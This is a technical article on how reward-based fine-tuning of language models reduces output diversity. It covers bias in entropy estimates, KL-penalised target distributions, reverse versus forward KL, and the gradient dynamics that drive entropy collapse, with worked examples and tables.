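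Answer entropy is harder to estimate, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the responses that lead to it. It is usually estimated by sampling some responses and putting the proportion that give each answer into the entropy formula, but this estimate is too low on average. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) explains that the entropy function is concave, so random errors in the proportions lower the estimate more than they raise it. For example, with two tosses of a fair coin, the estimate is zero if the tosses agree and 0.69, the true value, if they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.35. No estimate based on the counts is unbiased for every distribution, because the expected value of any estimate from a fixed number of samples is a polynomial in the probabilities, and entropy, which contains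 logarithms, is not. The probability that two sampled answers agree is a polynomial, and the proportion of agreeing pairs in the sample is an unbiased estimate of it.

With few samples, the entropy estimate can be far too low. Twenty samples contain at most 20 different answers, so the estimate cannot exceed ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely ideas for a story and training reduces them to 100. The true entropy falls from 6.91 to 4.61 nats, but the average estimate from 20 samples falls only from 2.98 to 2.87, a drop of about 4%, even though the model has lost nine tenths of its ideas.

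The best-known remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which adds (K − 1)/(2N) to the estimate, where K is the number of possible outcomes and N the number of samples. For 20 draws from the four-response example, the uncorrected estimate averages about 1.20. The correction adds 3/40, or 0.075, which brings it to the true value of 1.28. But the correction works only when K is known and small compared with N. For the 1,000 story ideas, it would add 999/40, about 25 nats, to an entropy that cannot exceed 6.91. If K were replaced by the number of different ideas in the sample, which is at most 20, the correction would add less than half a nat. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) separates corrections like this one, for a known or very small number of outcomes, from those for a large and unknown number.

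When the number of possible outcomes is unknown, statisticians estimate how much probability the sample has missed. If 5 of 20 responses have a meaning that occurs only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 5/20 of the model's probability belongs to unseen meanings. The Chao–Shen estimator, which comes from ecology, reduces the observed proportions to account for this unseen probability. It also gives extra weight to rare outcomes, to compensate for similar ones that the sample missed. The method fails if all 20 responses have different meanings, because it then estimates that all the probability belongs to unseen meanings. In that case, the sample provides only a lower limit on the entropy.

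McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested these corrections on semantic entropy with ten responses per question, a common sample size. They measured error against an estimate from 100 responses and their probabilities, which stood in for the true entropy. On biomedical questions, which can have several correct answers, the mean squared error of the plain count was between 1.64 and 2.04 across the five models. The Chao–Shen estimator reduced it to between 0.96 and 1.31, and their own variant to between 0.69 and 0.83. Even a mean squared error of 0.7 means a typical miss of more than 0.8 nats, enough to more than double the effective number of meanings or cut it by more than half.

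Using the same sample size for every model makes a comparison fairer but does not remove the bias, because the estimate falls furthest below the true entropy where variety is greatest. When Arora and colleagues repeated an earlier study of the link between nouns' grammatical gender and the adjectives that modify them, a better estimator nearly halved the measured effect. In a comparison before and after training, the bias usually makes the decline in entropy look smaller instead, because the sample misses more of the original model's answers. Wu and colleagues calculated answer entropies from counts of 32 responses, so the true declines were probably larger than those in the table.

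## The distribution that a reward objective asks for

Wu and colleagues compared finished models, so their measurements combine the effects of the training objective, the algorithm and the network. We can isolate the effect of the objective by assuming that training maximises it exactly. The resulting distribution over responses is called the target distribution, and its entropy measures the variety that would remain after such training.

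### Reward without a penalty

Suppose that A, B, C and D earn rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so its expected reward is 0.8. Expected reward is an average of the four rewards, so it reaches its maximum of 1 only if the policy always gives A. The target distribution therefore has an entropy of zero, and this would be true even if B and C earned 0.9999.

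Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They distinguish it from the more familiar problems of a model trying too few responses during training and a reward misrepresenting what people want. Even if the model tried every possible text during training and the reward matched people's preferences exactly, all the probability would still go to the best text.

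Korbak and colleagues concede that a user who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best output, in which case always receiving A is no loss. But they point out that a full distribution lets developers measure a model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples. A user who wants ten ideas for a story needs variety, but as long as the reward scores each response separately, no choice of scores can make a varied policy better than one that always gives the top-scoring idea. To favour variety, the objective needs a term that depends on the other responses or on the policy's own probabilities, as the KL penalty does.

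When several responses tie for the highest reward, the objective no longer determines the entropy. Let A, B and C be right answers with a reward of 1, and D a wrong answer with a reward of 0. A policy that always gives A has an entropy of 0, and one that gives A, B and C equally often has an entropy of 1.10, but both have an expected reward of 1. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every distribution confined to right answers maximizes this objective. How much variety remains then depends on the starting policy and how the algorithm updates it.

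### The target with a KL penalty

With the penalty, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Taking −β outside the sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [ln π(y) − ln π₀(y) − r(y)/β]

The last two terms in the bracket are minus the logarithm of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). These products are positive but do not add up to one, so divide them by their total, Z:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

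Substituting ln π\*(y) + ln Z for ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β turns the objective into

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so maximising reward under this penalty is equivalent to minimising the divergence from π\*. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals π\*. This target adds r/β to the log-probability of each response and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

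*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, which handles the constraint that the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] has the same value for every response, so moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, that value is 0.924. D earns no reward, but its probability is so far below its probability in the reference model that the penalty term alone equals 0.924.

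| β | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 1.17 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.00001 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the expected reward by 0.11 and cuts the effective number of responses almost in half. The last step, to 0.01, raises the reward by only 0.03 more and removes nearly all the remaining variety.

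Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. For rewards of 1 and 0, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing the desired accuracy and calculating β from it. The odds of a right answer under the target distribution are exp(1/β) times the odds under the reference model. To reach 90% accuracy, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.46 if it is right half the time.

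GRPO complicates this because it divides the rewards, but not the penalty, by the rewards' standard deviation within the group. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that the policies GRPO converges to do not follow the exponential formula, and that the penalty has less effective weight when a policy is more concentrated. With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a model that is right half the time and about 0.1 for one that is right 99% of the time, so the penalty has only a fifth as much weight relative to the reward in the second case. The formula with a fixed β is therefore only an approximation for GRPO, and it overstates how strongly the penalty restrains a model that has become accurate.

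### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for the target as a Bayesian update. In Bayesian statistics, one multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it accounts for the evidence, then rescales to get a posterior distribution. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence that a response is good, and the target is the posterior. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the target is the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive.

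If a judge accepts A every time, B and C 82% of the time, and D 37% of the time, then drawing responses from the reference model and discarding those the judge rejects produces exactly the target for β = 1. The acceptance rates are exp(r − 1), chosen so that the best response always passes. For β = 0.1, ten such judges must independently accept a response, so B and C pass 14% of the time and D passes once in 22,000 tries. For β = 0.001, a thousand judges must accept it. Using a small β therefore means treating the reward as very strong evidence, and a reward model that only approximates people's preferences may not be reliable enough to justify that.

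Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the fluency and diversity of the original model. The claim is safer for fluency, because text that is very improbable under the reference model stays improbable under the target unless its reward is high enough to compensate. Diversity depends on β, because the reward acts as evidence, and a smaller β gives that evidence more weight and can make the posterior narrower.

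Their interpretation also separates two ways training can go wrong, either of which can reduce variety. The target may poorly describe what people want, or training may produce a policy far from the target.

### Comparing two responses

Z is the same for every response, so it cancels when one divides the probability of one response by that of another:

ln[π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂)] = ln[π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

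*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its analysis on this formula and gives 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. If the two were equally likely under the reference model, the lower-scoring one would never appear in practice. A gap of 0.0001 would multiply the odds by only 1.1. The target therefore puts almost all its probability on responses whose rewards are within a few multiples of β of the best, unless the reference model strongly favours lower-scoring ones.

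This matters most for RLHF, because a reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score. If it scores two equally good jokes 0.71 and 0.70, then at β = 0.001 the difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the first joke over the second by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The trained model would then almost never produce the second joke, because of a difference that may be noise in the reward model.

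When a rare response earns a higher reward than a common one, the two have equal probability in the target at one value of β, which is the gap in reward divided by the gap in log-probability under the reference model. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one group of responses has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and another has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two groups are equally probable at β = 0.25 / 1.90 = 0.13. The target gives the higher-reward group more probability than the other below that value and less above it. Lowering β can therefore make a rare response more probable than a common one, but only if its reward is higher.

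### How entropy changes along the way

Let λ = 1/β, so that λ is zero at the reference model and grows as the penalty weakens. As λ increases, the probability of each response in the target changes at the rate

dπ(y)/dλ = π(y) [r(y) − E[r]]

A response gains probability if its reward is above the current average, and loses probability if it is below. To find the effect on entropy, differentiate −Σ π ln π. One part of the result is the sum of all the changes in probability, which is zero because probabilities always add up to one. What remains is

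dH/dλ = −Cov(ln π, r)

The covariance is positive when the more probable responses tend to earn more, and in that case entropy falls. Since ln π equals ln π₀ + λr minus a constant, the slope can also take the form

dH/dλ = −Cov(ln π₀, r) − λ Var(r)

Liu (2026) proves this identity in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* for a model of training in which the outcomes are problem-solving strategies. The variance is never negative, so the last term can only lower entropy, and it has no effect at λ = 0. At that point, entropy falls if the reference model's more probable responses tend to get higher rewards, and rises if they tend to get lower ones. For the rewards 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the initial covariance is 0.11, so entropy falls from the start.

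When only D earns a reward, entropy rises at first because the covariance starts at −0.10. The effective number increases from 3.6 to a peak of 3.9 at β = 0.88, where D has a probability of 0.26. As D gains more probability, the distribution becomes more uneven, and the effective number falls to 1.0 by β = 0.1. Entropy can therefore rise at first even when the objective's target distribution has almost none.

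As β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model restricted to the responses with the highest reward. Its entropy goes to zero if there is a single best response. If several are tied, they keep their relative proportions from the reference model.

### Harmless and harmful loss

Shannon's rule for successive choices makes it possible to separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of right ones. First choose whether the answer will be right, with probability c, and then choose a response within that group:

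H(π) = h(c) + c H(right) + (1 − c) H(wrong)

Here h(c) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right. H(right) is the entropy of the distribution over right answers, with their probabilities divided by c, and H(wrong) is the corresponding entropy for wrong answers. Lochab and colleagues define the same distribution over right answers and describe the collapse of diversity as its concentration on a few answers.

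The table applies the formula to the four responses, first when only A is right and then when A, B and C are all right.

| Right answers | Policy | h(c) | c H(right) | (1 − c) H(wrong) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reference model | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| A | Always A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A, B, C | Reference model | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 |
| A, B, C | Reference model without D | 0.00 | 1.06 | 0.00 | 1.06 |
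| A, B, C | Always A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When A is the only right answer, the fall in entropy from 1.28 to zero is harmless, because only wrong answers are lost. When A, B and C are all right, the same fall means that two right answers are lost. Total entropy cannot distinguish the two cases, because it starts at 1.28 and ends at zero in both.

The term c H(right) can also mislead, since it rises from 0.95 to 1.06 when the model stops giving D. H(right) itself stays at 1.06, because the variety among right answers has not changed. The term h(c) can rise as a model improves. For example, it rises from 0.33 to 0.69 if accuracy on a hard question increases from 10% to 50%.

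Even a drop in H(right) does harm only if the lost answers differed in more than their wording. No program can separate right chat responses from wrong ones, so measuring H(right) for chat first requires choosing a level of quality that counts as acceptable.

When rewards are exactly 1 and 0, any two right answers have the same reward, so by the log-ratio formula their ratio in the target is the same as in the reference model for any β. The same is true of any two wrong answers. H(right) and H(wrong) therefore don't change, and the objective only increases c. If A, B and C are right, the target approaches 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 as β falls. That distribution has an effective number of 2.9 out of a possible 3, the same as the reference model had among its right answers.

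If all three are acceptable but earn 1, 0.8 and 0.8, the effective number among them drops from 2.9 to 1.7 at β = 0.1, even though the target almost never gives D. The objective itself causes this harmful loss, because differences in reward between acceptable responses make the target lose good answers.

### Reverse and forward KL

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), is called the reverse KL. To try to keep more variety, some projects use the forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages over responses from the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues say that GRPO may have estimated the forward KL by accident.

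Reverse KL has a reputation for "mode seeking" and forward KL for "mass covering" because of a standard example in statistics, in which a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising the reverse KL from the curve to the distribution puts the curve on one of the peaks, while minimising the forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this difference arises because a single bell curve cannot have two peaks. When they fitted a distribution that could give each outcome its own probability, minimising either divergence recovered both peaks. For a model that flexible, the diversity of the result depends on the shape of the target distribution.

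With a forward penalty the target has a different shape:

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

The constant Λ is slightly above the highest reward, at whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. For the rewards 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the two penalties give these targets:

| β | Effective number, reverse KL | Effective number, forward KL | Probability of D, reverse KL | Probability of D, forward KL |
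|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.001 |

As β falls, the forward target narrows more slowly than the reverse target. Once β is small, the probability of a lower-scoring response falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially under the reverse penalty. Somebody who samples thousands of responses would notice the difference. But the forward penalty keeps some probability on the worthless D as well as on B and C, and at β = 0.01 A still gets 97% of the probability. Two responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio under either penalty.

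GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training on reward with a forward penalty is not, in general, equivalent to minimising a forward KL to any fixed target. Training with the reverse penalty is exactly equivalent to minimising a reverse KL to π\*, as the derivation of π\* showed. A policy trained with a forward penalty therefore does not necessarily cover everything that a forward KL fit would cover.

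### Is the objective designed to collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues give two separate arguments for the strong claim in their paper's title. One is that differences in reward have an exponential effect on the target distribution. When β is small and rewards vary, the target concentrates on the top-scoring responses, even if the reference model gave all the good ones equal probability. The title is fair in this case, because a perfect training algorithm would produce the collapse.

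The other argument concerns equal rewards, the usual situation in RLVR. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal if every high-reward response has a high probability. If the reference model gives one right answer 15 times as often as another, so does the target, whatever the value of β, and the target is therefore not multimodal by their definition. But the effective number of right answers is 1.3 in both the reference model and the target. The imbalance comes from the reference model, so "collapse" is the wrong word here if it means that training has destroyed variety.

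The formula still means that a neglected right answer will not catch up with a popular one just because both earn the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the target treats good answers equally. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* limits its claim to "common settings", but it counts equal verifiable rewards among them, and in that case it is too strong to say that the objective "induces diversity collapse".

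### When the model cannot reach the target

With rewards of 1 and 0, the target raises the chance of a right answer on every question that the reference model gets right only some of the time. But Wu and colleagues found that trained models lost more questions than they gained. If their result is sound, the losses must come from a difference between the target and the policies that training produces.

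One such difference arises because a single network answers every prompt. Liu proves that if each prompt had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient, no prompt's chance of success would ever fall. In Liu's model, however, all prompts share one mixture of strategies, and each strategy gains or loses probability according to its average success. Suppose that one method solves nine problems out of ten and another solves only the tenth. Their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, so at β = 0.1 the objective multiplies the odds of the first method over the second by e⁸, or about 3,000. The policy then almost never solves the tenth problem, although solving it brings the same reward as solving any other. This model exaggerates the conflict, because a real network can choose its method according to the prompt, but a network that cannot always tell which method a problem needs will still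 face some of it.

Dymetman describes a difficulty that arises even with a single prompt. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with all its wrong answers removed. Among policies that are always right, the filtered model has the smallest divergence from the reference model. In the example where A, B and C are right, its divergence is 0.11, against 0.92 for a policy that always gives A. The objective multiplies these divergences by β, so at β = 0.001 the filtered model scores only 0.0008 higher than the policy that always gives A.

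Such a small advantage disappears if the varied policy makes more than a few mistakes. At β = 0.001, a policy that keeps A, B and C in the right proportions but gives D more than about 0.08% of the time scores lower than one that always gives A. At β = 0.1, the varied policy could make mistakes about 9% of the time before it fell behind. Dymetman argues that a language model can easily learn to reproduce one right answer without error, whereas spreading probability correctly over all the right answers requires coordinated choices at every token. Dymetman also notes earlier work proving that, for some simple checkers, no standard language model can match the filtered model exactly. If varied policies always make some errors, a small β favours narrow ones.

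Dymetman tested the argument on sequences of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The reference model produced a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy chose each token based only on the previous one, so its choice of the last token could not depend directly on the first. Dymetman calculated the objective and its gradient exactly, which avoided sampling noise.

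| β | Entropy | Where the probability went |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% on 000, the rest over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 97% on 000, 111 and 222 together |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% on 000 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% on 000 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0, equivalent to about seven equally likely sequences. A policy with this restricted view can choose the last token correctly every time only if each middle token follows just one first token, which limits it to at most three of the nine correct sequences. Dymetman points out that other policies with the same restriction come much closer to the filtered model. But the one that covers the filtered model best, as measured by forward KL, is right only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model. This family of policies therefore has a trade-off between accuracy and variety, and a small β favours accuracy.

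The restriction does not explain the last stage of the collapse, from three sequences to one. A policy that divides its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions is also always right, and it diverges less from the reference model than a policy that always gives 000. It therefore scores higher at every value of β, and gradient ascent must have failed to find it. Dymetman found a similar failure with a policy that conditioned on both earlier tokens and could match the filtered model exactly. When β was small, ascent from the reference model still ended near a single sequence. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

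The same distinction is relevant to the disagreement about reverse KL. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that minimising reverse KL causes reasoning models to lose diversity, because it concentrates probability on some parts of the target and neglects others. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that this need not happen if the model can match its target and the optimiser finds the match. Dymetman's experiment shows how either condition can fail, even in a problem with only 27 possible responses.

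## How entropy falls during training

In Dymetman's experiment, gradient ascent ended with a policy concentrated near a single sequence, even though a policy spread over three would have scored higher. The policy never reached the target distribution, so the individual updates must explain the result. A short formula gives the effect of each update on entropy.

### The change from one update

Suppose an update changes each logit zᵢ by a small amount δᵢ. A response gains probability if its logit rises by more than the average rise, δ̄ = Σ pⱼ δⱼ:

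Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄)

As in the earlier calculation for target distributions, the change in entropy reduces to about −Σ Δpᵢ ln pᵢ. Substituting for Δpᵢ gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ pᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄) ln pᵢ = −Cov(ln p, δ)

Entropy falls when the logits of common responses rise more than those of rare ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* to explain entropy collapse, the fall of per-token entropy to near zero during training. The relationship holds for any small change to the logits of a softmax, whatever caused it, so the explanation also requires knowing how a training algorithm changes the logits.

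The simplest case is a policy in which every response has its own logit. The derivative of expected reward with respect to zᵢ is pᵢAᵢ, where Aᵢ is the advantage. Plain policy gradient with step size η therefore moves each logit by η pᵢAᵢ, and

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, pA)

The factor p arises because the model rarely samples a rare response, which therefore receives few updates. The natural policy gradient removes this factor. It measures the length of a step by how much the distribution changes, not by how much the parameters change, and it moves each logit by ηAᵢ:

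ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, A)

Cui and colleagues note that developers rarely use the natural gradient on language models, because it requires second-order calculations that take a lot of compute. They still apply its formula to PPO, which is also designed to limit how far the distribution moves. Exact natural-gradient steps whose sizes add up to λ turn the reference model into the KL-penalised target distribution for β = 1/λ, because an advantage differs from a reward only by a constant, which cancels in the softmax.

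In the four-response example, suppose only A receives a reward of 1. Under the natural gradient, the covariance is 0.4 × (1.2799 − 0.9163) = 0.145, where 1.2799 is the entropy and 0.9163 is the surprisal of A, so entropy falls by about 0.145η. If only D receives the reward, the covariance is −0.102, as before, and entropy rises by about 0.102η.

| Only response rewarded | Its probability | ΔH, natural gradient | ΔH, plain gradient |
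|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.145η | −0.042η |
| B | 0.3 | −0.023η | +0.006η |
| C | 0.2 | +0.066η | +0.022η |
| D | 0.1 | +0.102η | +0.014η |

Under the natural gradient, rewarding a single response lowers entropy if its probability is above exp(−H), which is 1 divided by the effective number of responses. Here that threshold is 0.28, and B's probability is just above it. Under the plain gradient, rewarding B raises entropy slightly, because the logit of A, the most common response, falls the most. The same η produces steps of different sizes in the two columns, so only the signs are comparable.

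The formula is accurate only for small steps. When A earns the reward and η is 0.1, the natural gradient lowers entropy by 0.0159, close to the predicted 0.0145. When η is 1, entropy falls by 0.27, almost twice the prediction.

In a real network, responses don't have separate logits, because they all depend on the same weights. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, a paper mainly from Apple, derive a version for this case:

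ΔH ≈ −η E[ A(a) L(a′) u(a)·u(a′) ]

Here a and a′ are two tokens drawn independently from the same next-token distribution, L is a token's log-probability minus the average, and u is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights. The dot product measures how much an update that favours a also favours a′. If a rare token and a common one have similar gradients, rewarding the rare token could lower entropy by also making the common one more likely. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive another token-level approximation with four factors, and argue that most existing remedies are limited because they adjust only one or two of them.

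The formula covers the full first-order change in entropy for whole responses, but for single positions it omits the effect of training on which texts the model writes, and therefore on which positions enter the average. Per-token entropy could fall without any change in the individual next-token distributions if the model began to write more predictable text.

### Why the covariance is usually positive

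When rewards are 1 or 0, the covariance between log-probability and reward depends on the chance of a right answer, c, and the entropies of the right and wrong responses:

Cov(ln π, r) = c(1 − c) [ H(wrong) − H(right) + ln(c / (1 − c)) ]

The bracket is the average surprisal of wrong responses minus that of right ones, so the covariance is positive if a typical right response is more probable than a typical wrong one. High accuracy alone does not guarantee this, because a model could spread its right answers over thousands of wordings and always word its wrong answer the same way.

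In practice, wrong responses seem to be more varied than right ones. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, measured the entropy of both while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The entropy of wrong responses was usually several times that of right ones, probably because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong.

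Pretraining also makes a model more likely to be right when it is confident, because the model learns from text in which correct statements often outnumber any particular error. Petrenko and colleagues mention projects that improved accuracy by rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer, or even by giving random rewards. They explain these results as sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on responses the model already favoured. Sharpening could improve accuracy only if those responses tended to be right.

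On hard problems the covariance can be negative, in which case finding a rare right answer raises entropy. But such answers seldom turn up during training. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no right answer and therefore have no effect. Even when a rare answer turns up, the rise in entropy is temporary, because the answer becomes common as training continues to reward it.

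A positive covariance doesn't necessarily mean that the model is losing good answers. With rewards of 1 and 0, exact natural-gradient updates follow the KL-penalised targets, which lower the probability of wrong answers only. A loss of good answers must have another cause, such as unequal rewards among acceptable responses, the factor p in the plain gradient, or random error in the updates.

### Testing the formula on a 7-billion-parameter model

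Cui and colleagues tested the plain-gradient formula on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO but without PPO's clipped objective, and used samples from the current policy, as the theory assumes. They treated each whole response as one outcome, computed the covariance within the group of responses to each prompt, and averaged over prompts.

The covariance and the drop in entropy at each step followed similar curves. Both were large early in training and later settled at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was higher for problems the model usually solved than for hard ones, as one would expect if the model's confidence is more reliable on easy problems.

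Cui and colleagues write in their abstract that the covariance and entropy values "matched exactly", which is too strong. They divided the log-probability of each response by its length and compared the resulting covariance with a change in per-token entropy, so neither quantity is exactly the one in the theorem. The experiment supports the formula as an explanation of when entropy falls quickly or slowly, but does not show that the formula predicts the size of each fall.

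The early drop also appeared in a broader set of experiments on 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, where an average of 73% of the fall in entropy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. The formula predicts such a slowdown as a policy becomes concentrated. If the four responses had probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, rewarding only A would lower entropy by 0.005η under the plain gradient, compared with 0.042η in the original example.

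To find which tokens matter most, Cui and colleagues calculated a term for every token in the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B. Each term is the token's log-probability minus the batch average, multiplied by the token's advantage minus the batch average. The mean of these terms is the covariance in the natural-gradient formula, estimated over the whole batch. The last column below multiplies each group's mean by its share of the tokens.

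| Tokens with the largest terms | Mean term | Contribution to the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 | 0.001 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 | 0.006 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 | 0.028 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 | 0.070 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| All tokens | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The overall mean is small because large positive and negative terms almost cancel. The top half of the tokens contributes 0.076, so the bottom half must contribute about −0.073. Removing the top 0.2% would lower the mean from 0.003 to about −0.003, and the formula would predict a rise in entropy. This helps explain why Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, two methods that Cui and colleagues propose, can control entropy by restraining at most 0.2% of tokens.

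The largest terms probably come from improbable tokens in wrong responses. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a common token's log-probability can be only slightly above the average, while a rare token's can be many nats below it. If the rare token also has a negative advantage, multiplying the two gives a large positive term. Such tokens would rank much lower under the plain-gradient formula, which also multiplies each term by the token's probability. Another limitation is that the calculation compares tokens from different positions, while the theory compares the possible tokens at one position. The table shows that a few tokens dominate this measure, but their share of the fall in entropy may be different.

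Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. They divide tokens into those whose updates raise entropy and those whose updates lower it, and find that the entropy-lowering tokens consistently outweigh the others.

### Why equally good answers separate

The plain gradient can make a model lose right answers even when they all earn the same reward. Suppose a prompt has two right answers, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.2 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −0.8. The plain gradient multiplies each advantage by the answer's probability, so the logits change by 0.12η, 0.04η and −0.16η. The more common right answer therefore becomes more likely relative to the other.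 The natural gradient raises both logits by 0.2η, which keeps the ratio of the two answers' probabilities at three to one.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule for the plain gradient in very small steps:

d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

If two answers have the same positive advantage, the more probable one gains more probability, which makes its next update even larger. Even if the two start out equally probable, any chance difference between them will grow.

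In the three-answer example, one can calculate how far this goes. While the two right answers have equal advantages, the difference between their values of exp(−z), where z is an answer's logit, stays constant, and so does the sum of all three logits. These two constraints determine the whole path the logits follow.

| Accuracy | Common right answer | Rare right answer | Ratio | Effective number of right answers |
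|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.18 | 3.9 | 1.66 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 10 | 1.35 |
| 99.9% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 31 | 1.15 |

Most of the separation happens after the model becomes accurate. The probability of the rare right answer falls from 0.20 to 0.09 by the time accuracy reaches 99%, while the natural gradient would have raised it to 0.25. This drop is harmful by any measure that counts right answers.

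Sinha and colleagues argue that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable. Exponential growth requires roughly constant advantages, but with rewards of 1 and 0, the advantage of a right answer shrinks towards zero as wrong answers disappear. In the example, the ratio grows only about threefold each time the error rate falls tenfold. GRPO's division by the standard deviation moves the policy faster along the same path.

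They also attribute the collapse to the objective, regardless of the optimisation algorithm, but the natural gradient is a counterexample. It maximises the same expected reward and preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers. The collapse comes from how the plain gradient maximises that reward. Adding a KL penalty also changes the conclusion, because equally rewarded answers then keep their original ratio in the target distribution.

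The rule assumes separate logits, but Sinha and colleagues also observed collapse in a trained network. Their policy moved across a two-dimensional grid and earned a reward that depended on where it stopped. Four regions shared the highest reward, but GRPO put most of the probability on only one of them, even with an entropy bonus. A variant that divided each reward by the frequency of its outcome found all four.

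An earlier forum post by Turner and Einhorn, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes the fall in entropy to the update. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The baseline is a running estimate of the reward, with a learning rate so high that it always equals the latest reward. Each time the model samples "wedding" right after sampling "party", "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5, so its logit rises again. Four samples raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and its logit can grow without limit.

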